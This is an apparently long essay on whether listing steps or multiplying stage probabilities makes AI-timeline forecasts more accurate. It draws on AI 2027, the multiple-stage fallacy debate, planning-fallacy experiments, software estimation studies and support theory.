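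Lifland's experience is good evidence against adding years to a forecast by default. In 2021 he discounted early dates because he thought people interested in AI and its safety lean towards them, and this seems to have made his forecast worse. But he did not arrive at 2060 by adding up a list of steps, and his figures were roughly those of another forecaster. His later revisions are therefore weak evidence about whether lists of steps give dates that are too early.

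Kokotajlo's record is more relevant. According to AI Futures Project, his median for AGI stayed at 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025. It moved to 2028 in February, mainly because, he said, Lifland and Jurkovic's list of gaps had convinced him. By November it was 2030. A more detailed list of remaining work did make this forecaster's date later, though he suspected that a slowdown in one kind of training had made him more willing to believe the list. It is too early to tell whether the later date is more accurate.

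Greenblatt, who had replied that the human-only times were already long, added that overruns would not affect the progress multiplier. If unforeseen problems doubled the time that both people and AI systems needed, the ratio of the two times would stay the same. Newman answered that some delays might arise only with AI. For example, a company whose AI could do every part of its research might still need time to adopt it throughout the organisation.

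In his follow-up, Newman withdrew his claim about slow activities. He also accepted that the history of forecasts underestimating AI was valid evidence for ignoring Hofstadter's law, or conceivably for applying it in reverse. He still found the very large multipliers hard to believe, though he allowed that his intuition might be wrong, and he still wanted somebody to list everything that goes into making a new model.

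Newman then suggested another way to interpret recent progress. As AI improves, people see more of the details that separate it from human ability. They count the details AI has already mastered and conclude that progress is fast, but finding these details also suggests that many more remain. He admits that he has no real evidence for this beyond the gap between AI's test scores and its usefulness in practice. On this reading, rapid progress could support either a near date or a distant one, so the suggestion would need an independent measure of the remaining distance, such as how quickly AI is improving at messy work that no computer can grade.

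### What the argument needs to be true

This argument requires that forecasters often leave out necessary work. The evidence for this so far is mostly engineers' experience and their sayings about it. In *AI Timelines*, Erdil said that something important could easily be missing even if any particular thing he could name was unlikely to be it. Forecasters therefore can't rule out a missing step by answering proposed obstacles one at a time, but Erdil's point also gives them no idea how much time to add.

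Newman's argument also requires that the forecasters allowed too little for the missing work, but he doesn't estimate how much they should have allowed. AI 2027's takeoff forecast has no catch-all, but it bases some of the human-only times on how long the field took to get past earlier barriers, and those periods included plenty of surprises. The forecast for the superhuman coder does have a catch-all, and Lifland added more than a year on top of it.

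Finally, the argument holds only if the forgotten work delays the result. Work that a company can do alongside something else causes no delay, and if AI can help with the work, the delay depends on when the work is needed. Two years of forgotten human work would take 20 months at a progress multiplier of 1.2 but only about one month at a multiplier of 25. The argument is therefore much stronger for the period before the superhuman coder than for the period after it, unless AI cannot speed up the forgotten work.

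Forecasters can also overlook things that make progress faster. Lifland dates the Automated Coder later than his model does, but in January 2026 he put AGI a year and a half *earlier* than the model. AI Futures Project explains that he did so because the model left out AI's help with designing hardware and with the rest of the economy. Cotra pointed out in the 2023 conversation that an event expected in four years can come at most four years early, but it can come decades late. Overlooked factors therefore stretch the late end of a short forecast's range more than they move the median, which shifts only if hidden obstacles are more likely or larger than hidden shortcuts.

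Events since *AI 2027* came out suggest that any overrun has been modest. By mid-2026 Lifland and colleagues judged that AI was progressing about 70–90% as fast as in the story, so a year of the story's progress took about 13 to 17 months. The story was also faster than most of its authors' median forecasts, so some delay was to be expected even if they had left out no steps.

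## The case that long lists of steps give probabilities that are too low

A forecaster who worries about overlooking necessary work might list everything that has to go right, give each item a probability and multiply the probabilities. Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy in a 2016 Facebook post. He argued that such lists tend to make outcomes look much less likely than they are, and advised people not to reason this way at all.

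### Nate Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, from an early "free-for-all" through the Iowa and New Hampshire votes to a possible fight at the party's convention. He got 2% by assuming Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each stage, as he explains in a passage reprinted in HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015).

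By late March 2016, Trump had survived four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of surviving the last two, but bettors on prediction markets put it at about 75%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, which restates Yudkowsky's argument, accepts that a low forecast might have been reasonable in 2015. Silver's clearer mistake was to think that Trump would still have only an even chance at each remaining stage after surviving the first four.

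Yudkowsky thinks people make such mistakes mainly because they don't judge the later stages as if the earlier ones had succeeded. As a made-up example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the party can't stop Trump, in which case he survives each of six stages with a probability of 0.9. Otherwise he survives each with a probability of 0.4. Before the contest starts, his chance of surviving any particular stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50%, and raising that to the sixth power gives 1.6%. But his chance of surviving all six is 0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶, or about 11%, because a candidate who keeps winning is probably one the party can't stop. After four wins, his chance of surviving the last two stages is 72%.

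Forecasters who know this rule can still misapply it. Yudkowsky suspects that imagining a surprise changes people's minds much less than seeing it happen.

People also avoid probabilities near 1. Ten required stages at 0.90 each give 0.35, while ten at 0.97 each give 0.74. Few people could tell whether a stage deserves 0.90 or 0.97, but using 0.97 for every stage more than doubles the result. Someone who knew nothing about the ten stages and gave each one 50% would be 99.9% sure that the event won't happen. Yudkowsky thinks that readers who know about overconfidence are especially at risk, because 97% sounds reckless to them. Arbital adds that readers who know about the conjunction fallacy (judging a detailed event more likely than a simpler one that includes it) may also find a long list persuasive.

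Finally, a list can leave out other routes to the same outcome. Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that there was no convention fight, so he never faced the sixth stage as Silver had described it.

Silver later agreed that his forecast had been too low and thought 10% or 15% would have been appropriate, in a passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016). A 70% chance at each of the six stages would have given about 12%. But he mostly blamed his failure to build a statistical model, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump*, and he pointed out that one event is a poor test of a probability. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, argued that the data had favoured Trump for a long time and that Silver had gone beyond the data. If so, the six-stage method might have worked with better numbers. Yudkowsky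 also picked this forecast because it failed, so it can't show how often the method fails.

*AI 2027* adds up times instead of multiplying probabilities, so its forecasts avoid this fallacy, but someone trying to correct them could commit it. Suppose a critic thinks of ten tasks the forecasts left out and gives each a 90% chance of being finished by the end of 2028. Multiplying those chances would cut the probability of automated research by about two thirds. But if AI becomes good enough to do one of these tasks, it will probably be good enough to do most of the others, as Lifland expects. If the ten always succeeded or failed together, the probability should fall by only 10%.

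### Ten conditions for transformative AI

The best-known use of the method in AI forecasting is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer, then working on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who worked at OpenAI. They entered it in a contest held by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor, which they take to be $25 an hour. This includes physical work, so it is a much higher bar than automating AI research.

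| Condition | Chance, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
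| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Starting from a guess about how much computing the human brain does, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that running a human-level AI in 2023 would have cost about $1 million an hour. The third figure is so low because that cost would have to fall by a factor of 40,000. The second figure reflects their worry that AI can learn some skills only by acting in the real world. Companies have had to send fleets of cars out on real roads to teach them to drive, whereas a computer can simulate millions of games of Go.

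They expected readers to bring up Silver, and included a section called "Is our framework a trick?" They say they took care to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages succeeding, and would otherwise have put the probability of the growth in chip production far below 46%. The same method gives 41% by 2100, equivalent to ten stages at about 91% each, so it doesn't always produce a tiny number.

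### Objections and replies

The two forecasters posted a version of their forecast on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* and answered many objections in the comments. The longest critique called the forecast "unnecessarily conjunctive" because success in one area can make up for failure in another. For example, better algorithms need less computing power. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average. The chance is 50%, but a forecaster who required each of the five to be above average would say 1 in 32, or about 3%.

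Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had multiplied conditional probabilities. The critic answered that this doesn't help if some of the stages are not required, such as avoiding a war over Taiwan, which would make AGI harder to build but not impossible. Sanders explained that the 70% was the chance that no war would delay AGI past 2043, so it already allowed for less damaging wars. This makes the figure easier to defend, but it also makes the stage about a delay, which faster progress elsewhere could cancel. The list included five kinds of events that could hold AI back and none that could speed it up.

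Another commenter added three "rerailments": an international race to build AGI, an expensive superintelligence that makes the missing discoveries, and an economic boom that greatly increases spending on AI. If each has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, which raises the whole forecast from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, the forecast would be about 3%. One of the two forecasters called adding such scenarios "very reasonable". The commenter admitted that a world decades away from AGI might need more than one lucky event to catch up.

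Several people also doubted that the probabilities fully took the earlier steps as given. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the risk of a severe depression at about 0.5% a year, but a depression seems less likely if AI is already doing a large share of the work. They worried about Taiwan because it makes most of the advanced chips, but the war step comes after a massive increase in chip production, which would probably make Taiwan less important. One of the two accepted this and said they might have relied too much on where factories are today.

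Sanders thought the biggest disagreement was about how quickly AI would improve itself. If AI takes over AI research early, it can help develop better training methods, cheaper chips and better robots, so those stages will tend to succeed together. He expected that AI would have to be much more capable before it could speed up progress that much. The ten figures therefore depend heavily on a view about automated AI research, even though it isn't one of the ten stages.

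As of late 2026, that view looks too pessimistic. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research there. If both are even roughly right, 60% was too low a probability of finding the algorithms by 2043. The 16% for cost also looks low, because OpenAI already uses agents for research tasks and couldn't do so routinely if they cost anything like $1 million an hour. This is only indirect evidence, since those agents can't do every human job.

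The 40% for learning speed is harder to judge. Sanders said in 2023 that he would become much more optimistic if, by 2030, self-driving cars could quickly learn the signs and rules of new countries. He would not change his mind if self-driving taxis were common across the United States but rare elsewhere.

Regulation remains a serious possibility. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for an international effort to develop ways to manage the speed of AI development. It is too early to score the stages about robots, wars, pandemics and depressions, because they cover the whole period to 2043.

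Someone who now treated the first three stages as certain and kept the other seven figures would get about 10%. Automating AI research doesn't require robots, and removing that stage raises the probability to 17%. If it doesn't require a massive increase in chip production either, the probability is 38%. Even that would be too low if automation came in 2027, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the risk of wars and depressions over 20 years.

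### Does multiplying stages help?

Yudkowsky also criticized a forecast by the blogger Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and that he had considered other routes to revival but thought them too unlikely to matter. He conceded that it is very hard to properly imagine that several surprising things have already happened. His first version also had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. Anyone who adds a catch-all to every stage, instead of one to the whole list, risks the same problem.

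Kaufman still thinks the method is good, because it makes forecasters think through the steps and helps them avoid the planning fallacy. He points out that businesses use it to predict sales. An online shop can estimate what share of visitors will look at a product, what share of those will put it in their basket and what share of those will pay. But the shop has records for each step, while someone forecasting AGI has to guess, so this is weak evidence that the method works for AGI. A reader of Yudkowsky's post passed on a more relevant comment from someone who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, and remembered the top forecasters multiplying stages "all the time". That is one person's memory, and Kaufman wanted to see many more examples.

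niplav (2024), another blogger, tested the method on GPT-4, using 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers became known after the model's training data ended. One prompt asked for a probability and nothing else. The other told GPT-4 to list conditions that were necessary and sufficient, estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiply.

niplav compared the answers by log score, which is the average logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores −0.693 with natural logarithms. GPT-4 scored −0.439 when it answered directly and −0.206 when it multiplied. That is roughly the difference between giving the right answer 64% and giving it 81%.

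niplav had expected the opposite result, with 75% confidence. The new explanation was that multiplying does push probabilities towards zero, but also makes the forecaster think more carefully, which matters more. The experiment can't separate these effects. The direct prompt forbade any explanation, so GPT-4 might have improved just as much if it had been allowed to reason in some other way. niplav thought it slightly more likely than not that simply asking the model to think step by step would work even better. If most of the questions resolved "no", a bias towards zero would also have *helped* the score. One run with a 2023 model is very weak evidence about newer models, many of which reason before answering anyway, and weaker still about people forecasting events decades away.

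In a 2006 review that niplav quotes, Lawrence and colleagues also found surprisingly little research on whether people forecast better when they divide a judgment into parts. A few experiments found that people extended a series of past figures more accurately when they estimated the trend and the seasonal swings separately. But dividing a judgment can make it worse if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if there are so many that people get tired. niplav notes that separating a trend from seasonal swings is quite different from multiplying the probabilities of required events, and estimated that four forecasters could run a small test of the multiplying method in less than six hours.

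### The opposite error

A list of alternative routes can make an event look too likely. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If each has a 3% chance, it is 26%. So if 3% is right, a forecaster who is reluctant to go that low will overestimate the event, and adding more routes can raise the estimate further. Subadditivity, people's tendency to give the parts of an event more probability in total than the whole, also leads to overestimates.

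Routes can also fail together. Several plans for automating AI research might depend on models continuing to improve with more computing power, and all of them could fail if that improvement stopped. The three "rerailments" that raised the 2043 forecast to 14% could fail together in the same way. It would not be hard to think of ten rerailments, and at 5% each they would have raised the forecast to about 40%.

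Kaufman suggests comparing the parts with the whole. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a war, 50% to a war with Russia and 50% to a war with China. Unless the two wars could only happen together, the chance of a war must be more than 50%, so at least one of the three figures is wrong. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders similarly warn about counting scenarios. A forecaster who lists two good scenarios and 20 bad ones might put the chance of a good outcome at 9%, while one who lists 20 good and two bad might put it at 91%, even though each may only have spent longer imagining one side.

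## Does listing subtasks make time estimates longer and more accurate?

In principle, a longer list of work to be done should lead people to estimate a later date. Psychologists have tested this, mostly on errands, student assignments and small software projects. There is some evidence for three separate claims: that such lists make people's estimates longer, that they make the estimates more accurate, and that they push an estimate too high if it was about right before.

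### How late people finish

Psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. They thought people predict how long a task will take by imagining themselves doing it and largely ignore how long similar tasks took.

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 university students when they would hand in their final-year theses. The 33 who finished had expected to need another 34 days on average, but took 55.5. The other four still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the average error for all 37 was larger. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by then.

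Everyday tasks ran over too. Students expected to finish a school project in 5.8 days and took 10.7. For personal tasks, such as fixing a bicycle, they expected 5.0 days and took 9.2. They said they were 74% sure of finishing the school projects by the dates they predicted, but finished only 37% of them by then. In another experiment, students expected to take 6.0 days and took only 7.1. They had written down their deadlines before making a prediction, which may have kept them realistic. The overruns ranged from under 20% to over 80%, so a forecaster can't take a standard correction from these experiments and apply it to AI.

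Buehler and colleagues also had students think aloud while they made their predictions. About 71% of their remarks were about their plans, 7% about past experience and only 3% about problems that might come up. Getting people to think about problems doesn't necessarily help. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) found that people asked to describe how a task might go badly disregarded their descriptions when they predicted a finishing time.

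People can finish a task late even if they remembered every subtask. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, distinguish the time someone spends working on a task from the date they finish it, and note that people are more prone to optimism about the date. A student whose thesis is three weeks late may have estimated the writing time correctly but lost three weeks to other courses, and in that case listing the chapters wouldn't have helped.

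### Why a list makes an estimate longer

Kruger and Evans (2004) thought that people underestimate how long a task will take partly because they don't think of all its parts. They took the idea from support theory, an account of how people judge probabilities. To test it, they asked people how many days their Christmas shopping would take, and had some of them first list everyone they had to buy a present for. Those who wrote a list gave longer estimates.

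Listing subtasks also lengthened estimates for getting ready for a date and for formatting a document to match a printed copy. In the document task, people first listed the changes they needed to make, such as adding italics and special characters. Wiese and colleagues note that the effect was weaker for tasks with few parts. This fits the explanation, since someone with only two things to do is unlikely to forget one of them.

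Forsyth and Burt (2008) asked people to estimate the time for each part of a task separately and then added up the estimates, rather than having people list the parts and make one overall estimate. In all three experiments, the sum was larger than the time people allowed for the whole task. The tasks included office chores such as delivering letters, making phone calls and proofreading. One group estimated the first three chores together and the last three separately, while another group did the reverse.

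Both groups knew about all six chores, so remembering forgotten work can't explain why the separate estimates added up to more time. Rounding probably isn't the cause either. Someone who rounds three short chores up to the next five minutes will overshoot by more than someone who rounds once, but the sum was still larger when participants marked their estimates on a time line instead of giving a number. People may just be less likely to underestimate small tasks than large ones.

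This makes AI 2027's list of seven gaps before the superhuman coder harder to interpret, because Lifland and Jurkovic estimated each gap and added up the estimates. Their method could have given a later date than a single overall guess even if they had not thought of any new work while writing the list. The list was Kokotajlo's main reason for adding a year to his AGI forecast. It may have helped him see real obstacles he had underrated, but this doesn't follow from his longer forecast, because office workers who had forgotten no chores would also have given a longer estimate.

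### When a longer estimate is a better one

Kruger and Evans found that lists reduced underestimation, but they couldn't tell whether the lists had made people more realistic or had just added time. Peetz, Buehler and colleagues (2015) point out in *Bigger Not Better* that the participants' predictions were always too low to begin with, so anything that raised them would have helped. The lists also did little to improve predictions of who would take longer than others, which might have improved if each person had corrected their own omissions.

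Forsyth and Burt's experiments with office chores are more informative, because people overestimated how long the chores would take in one experiment and underestimated it in another. Each cell below gives the average errors for two sets of chores.

| Usual tendency | Estimated together | Estimated separately |
|---|---|---|
| Too long | 2% and 5% too long | 9% and 10% too long |
| Too short | 13% and 26% too short | 0% and 8% too short |

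Separate estimates were longer in both experiments. They nearly removed the error where people had been too optimistic but increased it where they had already allowed enough time.

Peetz and colleagues found the same pattern with money. They asked people to predict their spending over a coming period, and had some list their expenses before predicting. Later they asked everyone how much they had spent. The figures are average dollar amounts.

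| Period or event | Predicted without a list | Actually spent | Predicted after a list | Actually spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week | 83 | 131 | 170 | 173 |
| A weekend | 60 | 73 | 117 | 79 |
| A vacation | 416 | 489 | 624 | 517 |
| A week, in a later experiment | 112 | 150 | 179 | 180 |
| A single event | 48 | 51 | 105 | 80 |

Listing made estimates much more accurate for ordinary weeks, which people had underestimated by a wide margin. For a single event, estimates were only $3 too low without a list but about $24 too high with one.

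An estimate's total could be correct even if many of its items are wrong. In the first experiment, people bought about as many things as they had listed, but they bought only about half of the items on their lists. Unforeseen purchases made up the difference. Similarly, a forecast of AI research could give an accurate date even if most of the obstacles it listed were the wrong ones.

These experiments have weaknesses. Nearly half of the people who started the first one dropped out, and the 64 who remained reported their spending from memory. Those who made a list first also spent more, $173 compared with $131, so some of the agreement between prediction and outcome may be luck. But the overshooting appeared for weekends, vacations and single events, and it matches what Forsyth and Burt found with time.

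A longer list of subtasks would improve a forecast of automated AI research only if the forecast is too early. Writing the list doesn't show whether it is, and the forecaster may well feel more careful afterwards even if the forecast is no better.

### Lists that change nothing or make the estimate shorter

Naming part of a task can also shorten an estimate. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas (2014), in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, gave 152 students a version of the document task in which the document was the same but the description varied. Students who read only a general description thought the formatting would take 8.5 minutes on average. The average was 12.7 minutes when the description mentioned adding special phonetic characters "among other things", and 6.2 minutes when it mentioned italics and boldface instead. Relative to the general description, the reduction was statistically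 clearer than the increase.

Hadjichristidis and colleagues think that naming an unusual part draws people's attention to it, and that people then judge the whole task by that part. Kruger and Evans give nearly the opposite explanation, that naming a part reminds people of work they would otherwise have left out.

The position of the named step seems to matter too. In the date task, people allowed 58 minutes when the question named no step, 74 when it mentioned taking off their jogging clothes, and 49 when it mentioned putting on the clothes they had chosen. Undressing accounted for only about four minutes. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people picture the steps after the named one in more detail than the steps before it.

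Naming a shower or getting dressed, which people think of anyway, made no statistically reliable difference. The average estimates were still higher when either was named, at 65 and 58 minutes against 49, so a larger experiment might have found an effect. Participants never formatted the document or went on the date, so these experiments can't show which estimates were more accurate.

If this carries over to AI, the examples in a question could matter as much as their number. A forecaster asked how long it will take to automate AI research, "including writing code", will probably think of work that AI already does quickly. If the example is instead "deciding which research projects to abandon", the forecaster will probably think of something slower. Swapping one example for the other could therefore change the date the same people give.

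Unlike listing subtasks, planning where, when and how to do a task can make people expect to finish sooner. In a study by Buehler and Griffin (2003), recounted in Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy*, people who described where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who were simply asked for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

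Listing the people to buy for made time estimates for the shopping longer, but describing the shopping trips made them more optimistic. This is probably because each name adds a present to buy, while people describing a trip imagine that the shops will be open and have what they want. *AI 2027* contains both kinds of detail. The list of gaps adds work, and the month-by-month story describes how that work gets done. Reading both could therefore lengthen or shorten someone's time estimate.

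Moher (2012), in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, a doctoral thesis with five studies, found that listing steps lengthened time estimates less for tasks in the distant future than for tasks coming up soon. Moher attributes this to people thinking of distant tasks in the abstract, which makes the steps they list too vague to add much time. For example, a plan for 2030 might list "do the research" as a single step, though the same person would split it into a dozen steps if the work were due to start next week.

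The effect may also depend on what kind of uncertainty people have in mind. Carney and Ülkümen (2023), in *Completion Time Estimates Under Epistemic versus Aleatory Uncertainty*, had 1,150 people estimate how long a recipe would take, with the same information split into either five steps or 15. Beforehand, people read an article that presented cooking as either a game of chance or a game of skill. The 15-step version led to longer estimates only among those who had read about chance. They may have seen each extra step as another opportunity for bad luck and delay, while those who had read about skill may have seen the extra steps as helpful instructions.

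Carney and Ülkümen found a similar pattern when 303 people estimated how long their own upcoming projects would take. The evidence for a difference between chance and skill in the recipe experiment is fairly weak for such a large sample (p = 0.04). They also did not compare the estimates with actual times. Still, the results suggest that a forecaster who sees automating AI research as a matter of skill could add ten steps to the plan without changing their predicted date.

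Some attempts to lengthen estimates or reduce the planning fallacy failed. Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, had online workers break down a to-do list and did not find that this reduced the planning fallacy. Wiese and colleagues also cite a 1997 study by Byram in which a similar approach didn't work. These results don't prove that there is no effect, and neither experiment repeated Kruger and Evans's exactly. But together with the mixed results above, they suggest that listing the steps often works but isn't a dependable correction.

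### Estimating software in parts

Software development is closer to AI research than shopping is. The evidence on whether software companies should estimate projects in parts is mixed, even though they have a strong interest in accurate estimates.

Connolly and Dean (1997), in *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, asked advanced programming students how long they would need for whole projects and for each subtask. Dividing the projects made estimates more accurate in only one of two experiments. The students also gave ranges that were far too narrow. Almost half of the actual times fell in the top or bottom 1% of these ranges, where only about 2% should have been. Dividing the projects didn't fix this, and neither did training or changes to the wording or order of the questions.

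In *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (Jørgensen, 2004), seven teams of professionals at a large Norwegian consultancy each estimated two projects that other people in the company had finished or almost finished. Each team estimated one project as a whole and the other by adding up estimates for its activities.

| | Project of 1,340 hours | Project of 766 hours |
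|---|---|---|
| Average estimate, as a whole | 1,413 hours | 1,091 hours |
| Average estimate, in parts | 1,406 hours | 999 hours |
| Average error, as a whole | 45% | 55% |
| Average error, in parts | 23% | 31% |

Estimating in parts roughly halved the error without making the estimates longer. Both methods gave averages that were too high, but the teams that estimated the projects as a whole disagreed more. For the larger project, their estimates ranged from 540 to 2,200 hours. Kruger and Evans had a different benefit in mind. The teams that worked through the activities may have been more accurate because they understood the job better. They spent about half of their discussion on understanding what the customer had asked for, compared with less than a third for the teams estimating the whole.

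The study had only seven teams, and the comparison was not quite fair because Jørgensen gave the teams more time to estimate in parts, and most of them were already used to doing it that way. Two teams also came within 12% of the right answer without a breakdown, by remembering how long a similar project had taken. Jørgensen concludes that companies should estimate in parts unless they have very similar past projects to go by, which is a reasonable reading of such a small study. He also cites a contrary experiment by Moløkken, in which professionals who divided up a project were more optimistic and less accurate than those who didn't.

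The teams' ranges were as bad as the students'. On average, the teams were 86% confident that the true figure lay between their minimum and maximum, but it did only 43% of the time. The estimation method made no difference to this. Teams with at least one member who claimed to know the work very well gave narrower ranges and missed more often. If forecasters of AI research behave like this, dividing the work more finely might improve their central dates but would not correct their overconfidence.

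Checklists seem to help with forgotten work in particular. In one comparison of real software projects, estimates made with a checklist were 10% too low on average, compared with 38% for those made without one. The teams that used a checklist may also have been more careful in other ways, so the checklist may not explain the whole difference.

There are few direct measurements of how much of a typical project goes into tasks that nobody planned. The closest figure comes from *Estimating Software Costs*, where the software-cost specialist Capers Jones writes that quality assurance, technical writing and integration can sometimes take more than 25% of the total effort. Plans don't usually treat these as separate phases. A plan that left out a quarter of the total effort would have to grow by a third to be right.

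The allowances for unknown unknowns in AI 2027's list of gaps each add less than a third. But Jones's figure of a third is at the upper end for familiar work that planners overlook, and it measures effort rather than time. Technical writers can work while programmers are still coding, so a third more effort doesn't necessarily mean a third more time.

### From errands to AI research

A list helps people remember work they already know about. Christmas shoppers know who their relatives are, and Jørgensen's teams had detailed specifications for systems much like ones their company had built before. There is no specification for automating AI research. A forecaster who wrote a list would probably include the things Newman complains about, such as cleaning data and checking models for safety, because people at AI companies do them every week, but would be much less likely to include a change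 of direction like Scalyr's, which the company's founder couldn't have listed at the start.

The tasks in these experiments are also much shorter, taking minutes, days or, at most, a few months, whereas the human-only times in AI 2027's takeoff forecast run to years or decades. Forsyth and Burt's result may depend on people allowing generous amounts of time for small chores, and may not apply to a research problem that takes several years. Moher's result also suggests that lists would have less effect here, since steps that far off are hard to imagine except in the abstract. So lists probably lengthen this sort of forecast by less than they lengthen estimates for errands, though nobody in these experiments estimated anything similar.

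The planning fallacy is mainly about people's own tasks. In their last experiment, Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when somebody else would finish, and the observers' estimates were too long. Lifland and the forecasters at FutureSearch are mostly predicting what employees of AI companies will do, so they may not share the students' optimism. But the observers also made more use of relevant past experience than the students did, and a forecaster of automated AI research has very little such experience to use.

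OpenAI's aim of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is more like a student's prediction of when they will finish a thesis than an outside forecast is. The company is predicting its own work, and it has a plan and good reasons to want the plan to succeed. Listing more subtasks would be more likely to improve OpenAI's date than that of an outside forecaster who has already added a year or two for surprises. The comparison with students is imperfect, though, because most of those who missed their own predictions still met their deadlines, and OpenAI may treat its publicly announced date as a deadline.

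## Does splitting an event into cases change its judged probability?

Many AI forecasts are probabilities, such as the chance of automated research by the end of 2028, rather than lengths of time. Naming the ways an event could happen, or fail to happen, can change these probabilities too. The effect is large when people judge each case separately and add up their answers. When a question only mentions some of the cases, the effect is less dependable and sometimes goes the other way.

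### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. If *s*(*A*) is the support for a description and *s*(*B*) is the support for its alternative, the judged probability of *A* is

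*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) ÷ (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

Rottenstreich and Tversky extended the theory in 1997. If *A* can happen in two ways, *A*₁ and *A*₂, which exclude each other, then

*s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁ or *A*₂) ≤ *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂).

A general description of an event therefore has at most as much support as a description that lists its cases, and that list has at most as much support as the cases have in total when each is judged separately. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) gives the example of "homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger", which cover the same killings.

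Suppose a forecaster's support for "AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028" is 30, and their support for "it won't" is 70. Only the ratio of these numbers matters. Naming some routes to automation might raise the 30 to 36, and naming some obstacles might raise the 70 to 100.

| What the question names | Support for automation | Support against | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 70 | 30% |
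| Routes to automation | 36 | 70 | 34% |
| Obstacles | 30 | 100 | 23% |
| Both | 36 | 100 | 26% |

Now suppose the forecaster judges three routes one at a time, with supports of 20, 15 and 10. Each time, the support for "not by this route" is 75, because the other two routes hardly come to mind. The probabilities are 20/95, 15/90 and 10/85, which add up to just under 50%, compared with the 30% the same forecaster gave the whole event.

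Naming a case can raise its support by reminding people of a possibility they had forgotten. *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* gives the example of someone who considers the alternatives to a guilty verdict but forgets that the jury might not agree. Naming a case can also raise its support when the person already had it in mind.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found both effects in doctors. They gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain, and told them she had only one condition. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and their average for "none of the above" was 50%. The other half saw a list that also named three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, which all of the doctors had presumably heard of. This group gave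 those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, which logically should also have been 50%. They gave gastroenteritis an average of 16%, compared with 31% from the doctors with the short list.

Forgetting can't explain what happened when 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. Each doctor judged one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
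| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| **Total** | **164%** |

A doctor judging whether a patient will live for one to ten years knows that the patient might live longer. The doctors also knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes. All four average estimates were higher than the rates in the medical literature.

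When Redelmeier and colleagues asked medical students about the same patient, one group gave him a 78% chance of surviving his stay in hospital and another gave him a 21% chance of dying there. These add up to 99%, so people don't simply exaggerate whatever a question asks about. The totals differ from 100% when the question names one possibility and lumps several others together. A single yes-or-no question about automation by 2028 should therefore be safer than separate questions about routes, but it isn't always safe. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, found cases where the total falls below 100%. They asked some people whether alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and others the reverse. Probably few people could think of much evidence for either answer.

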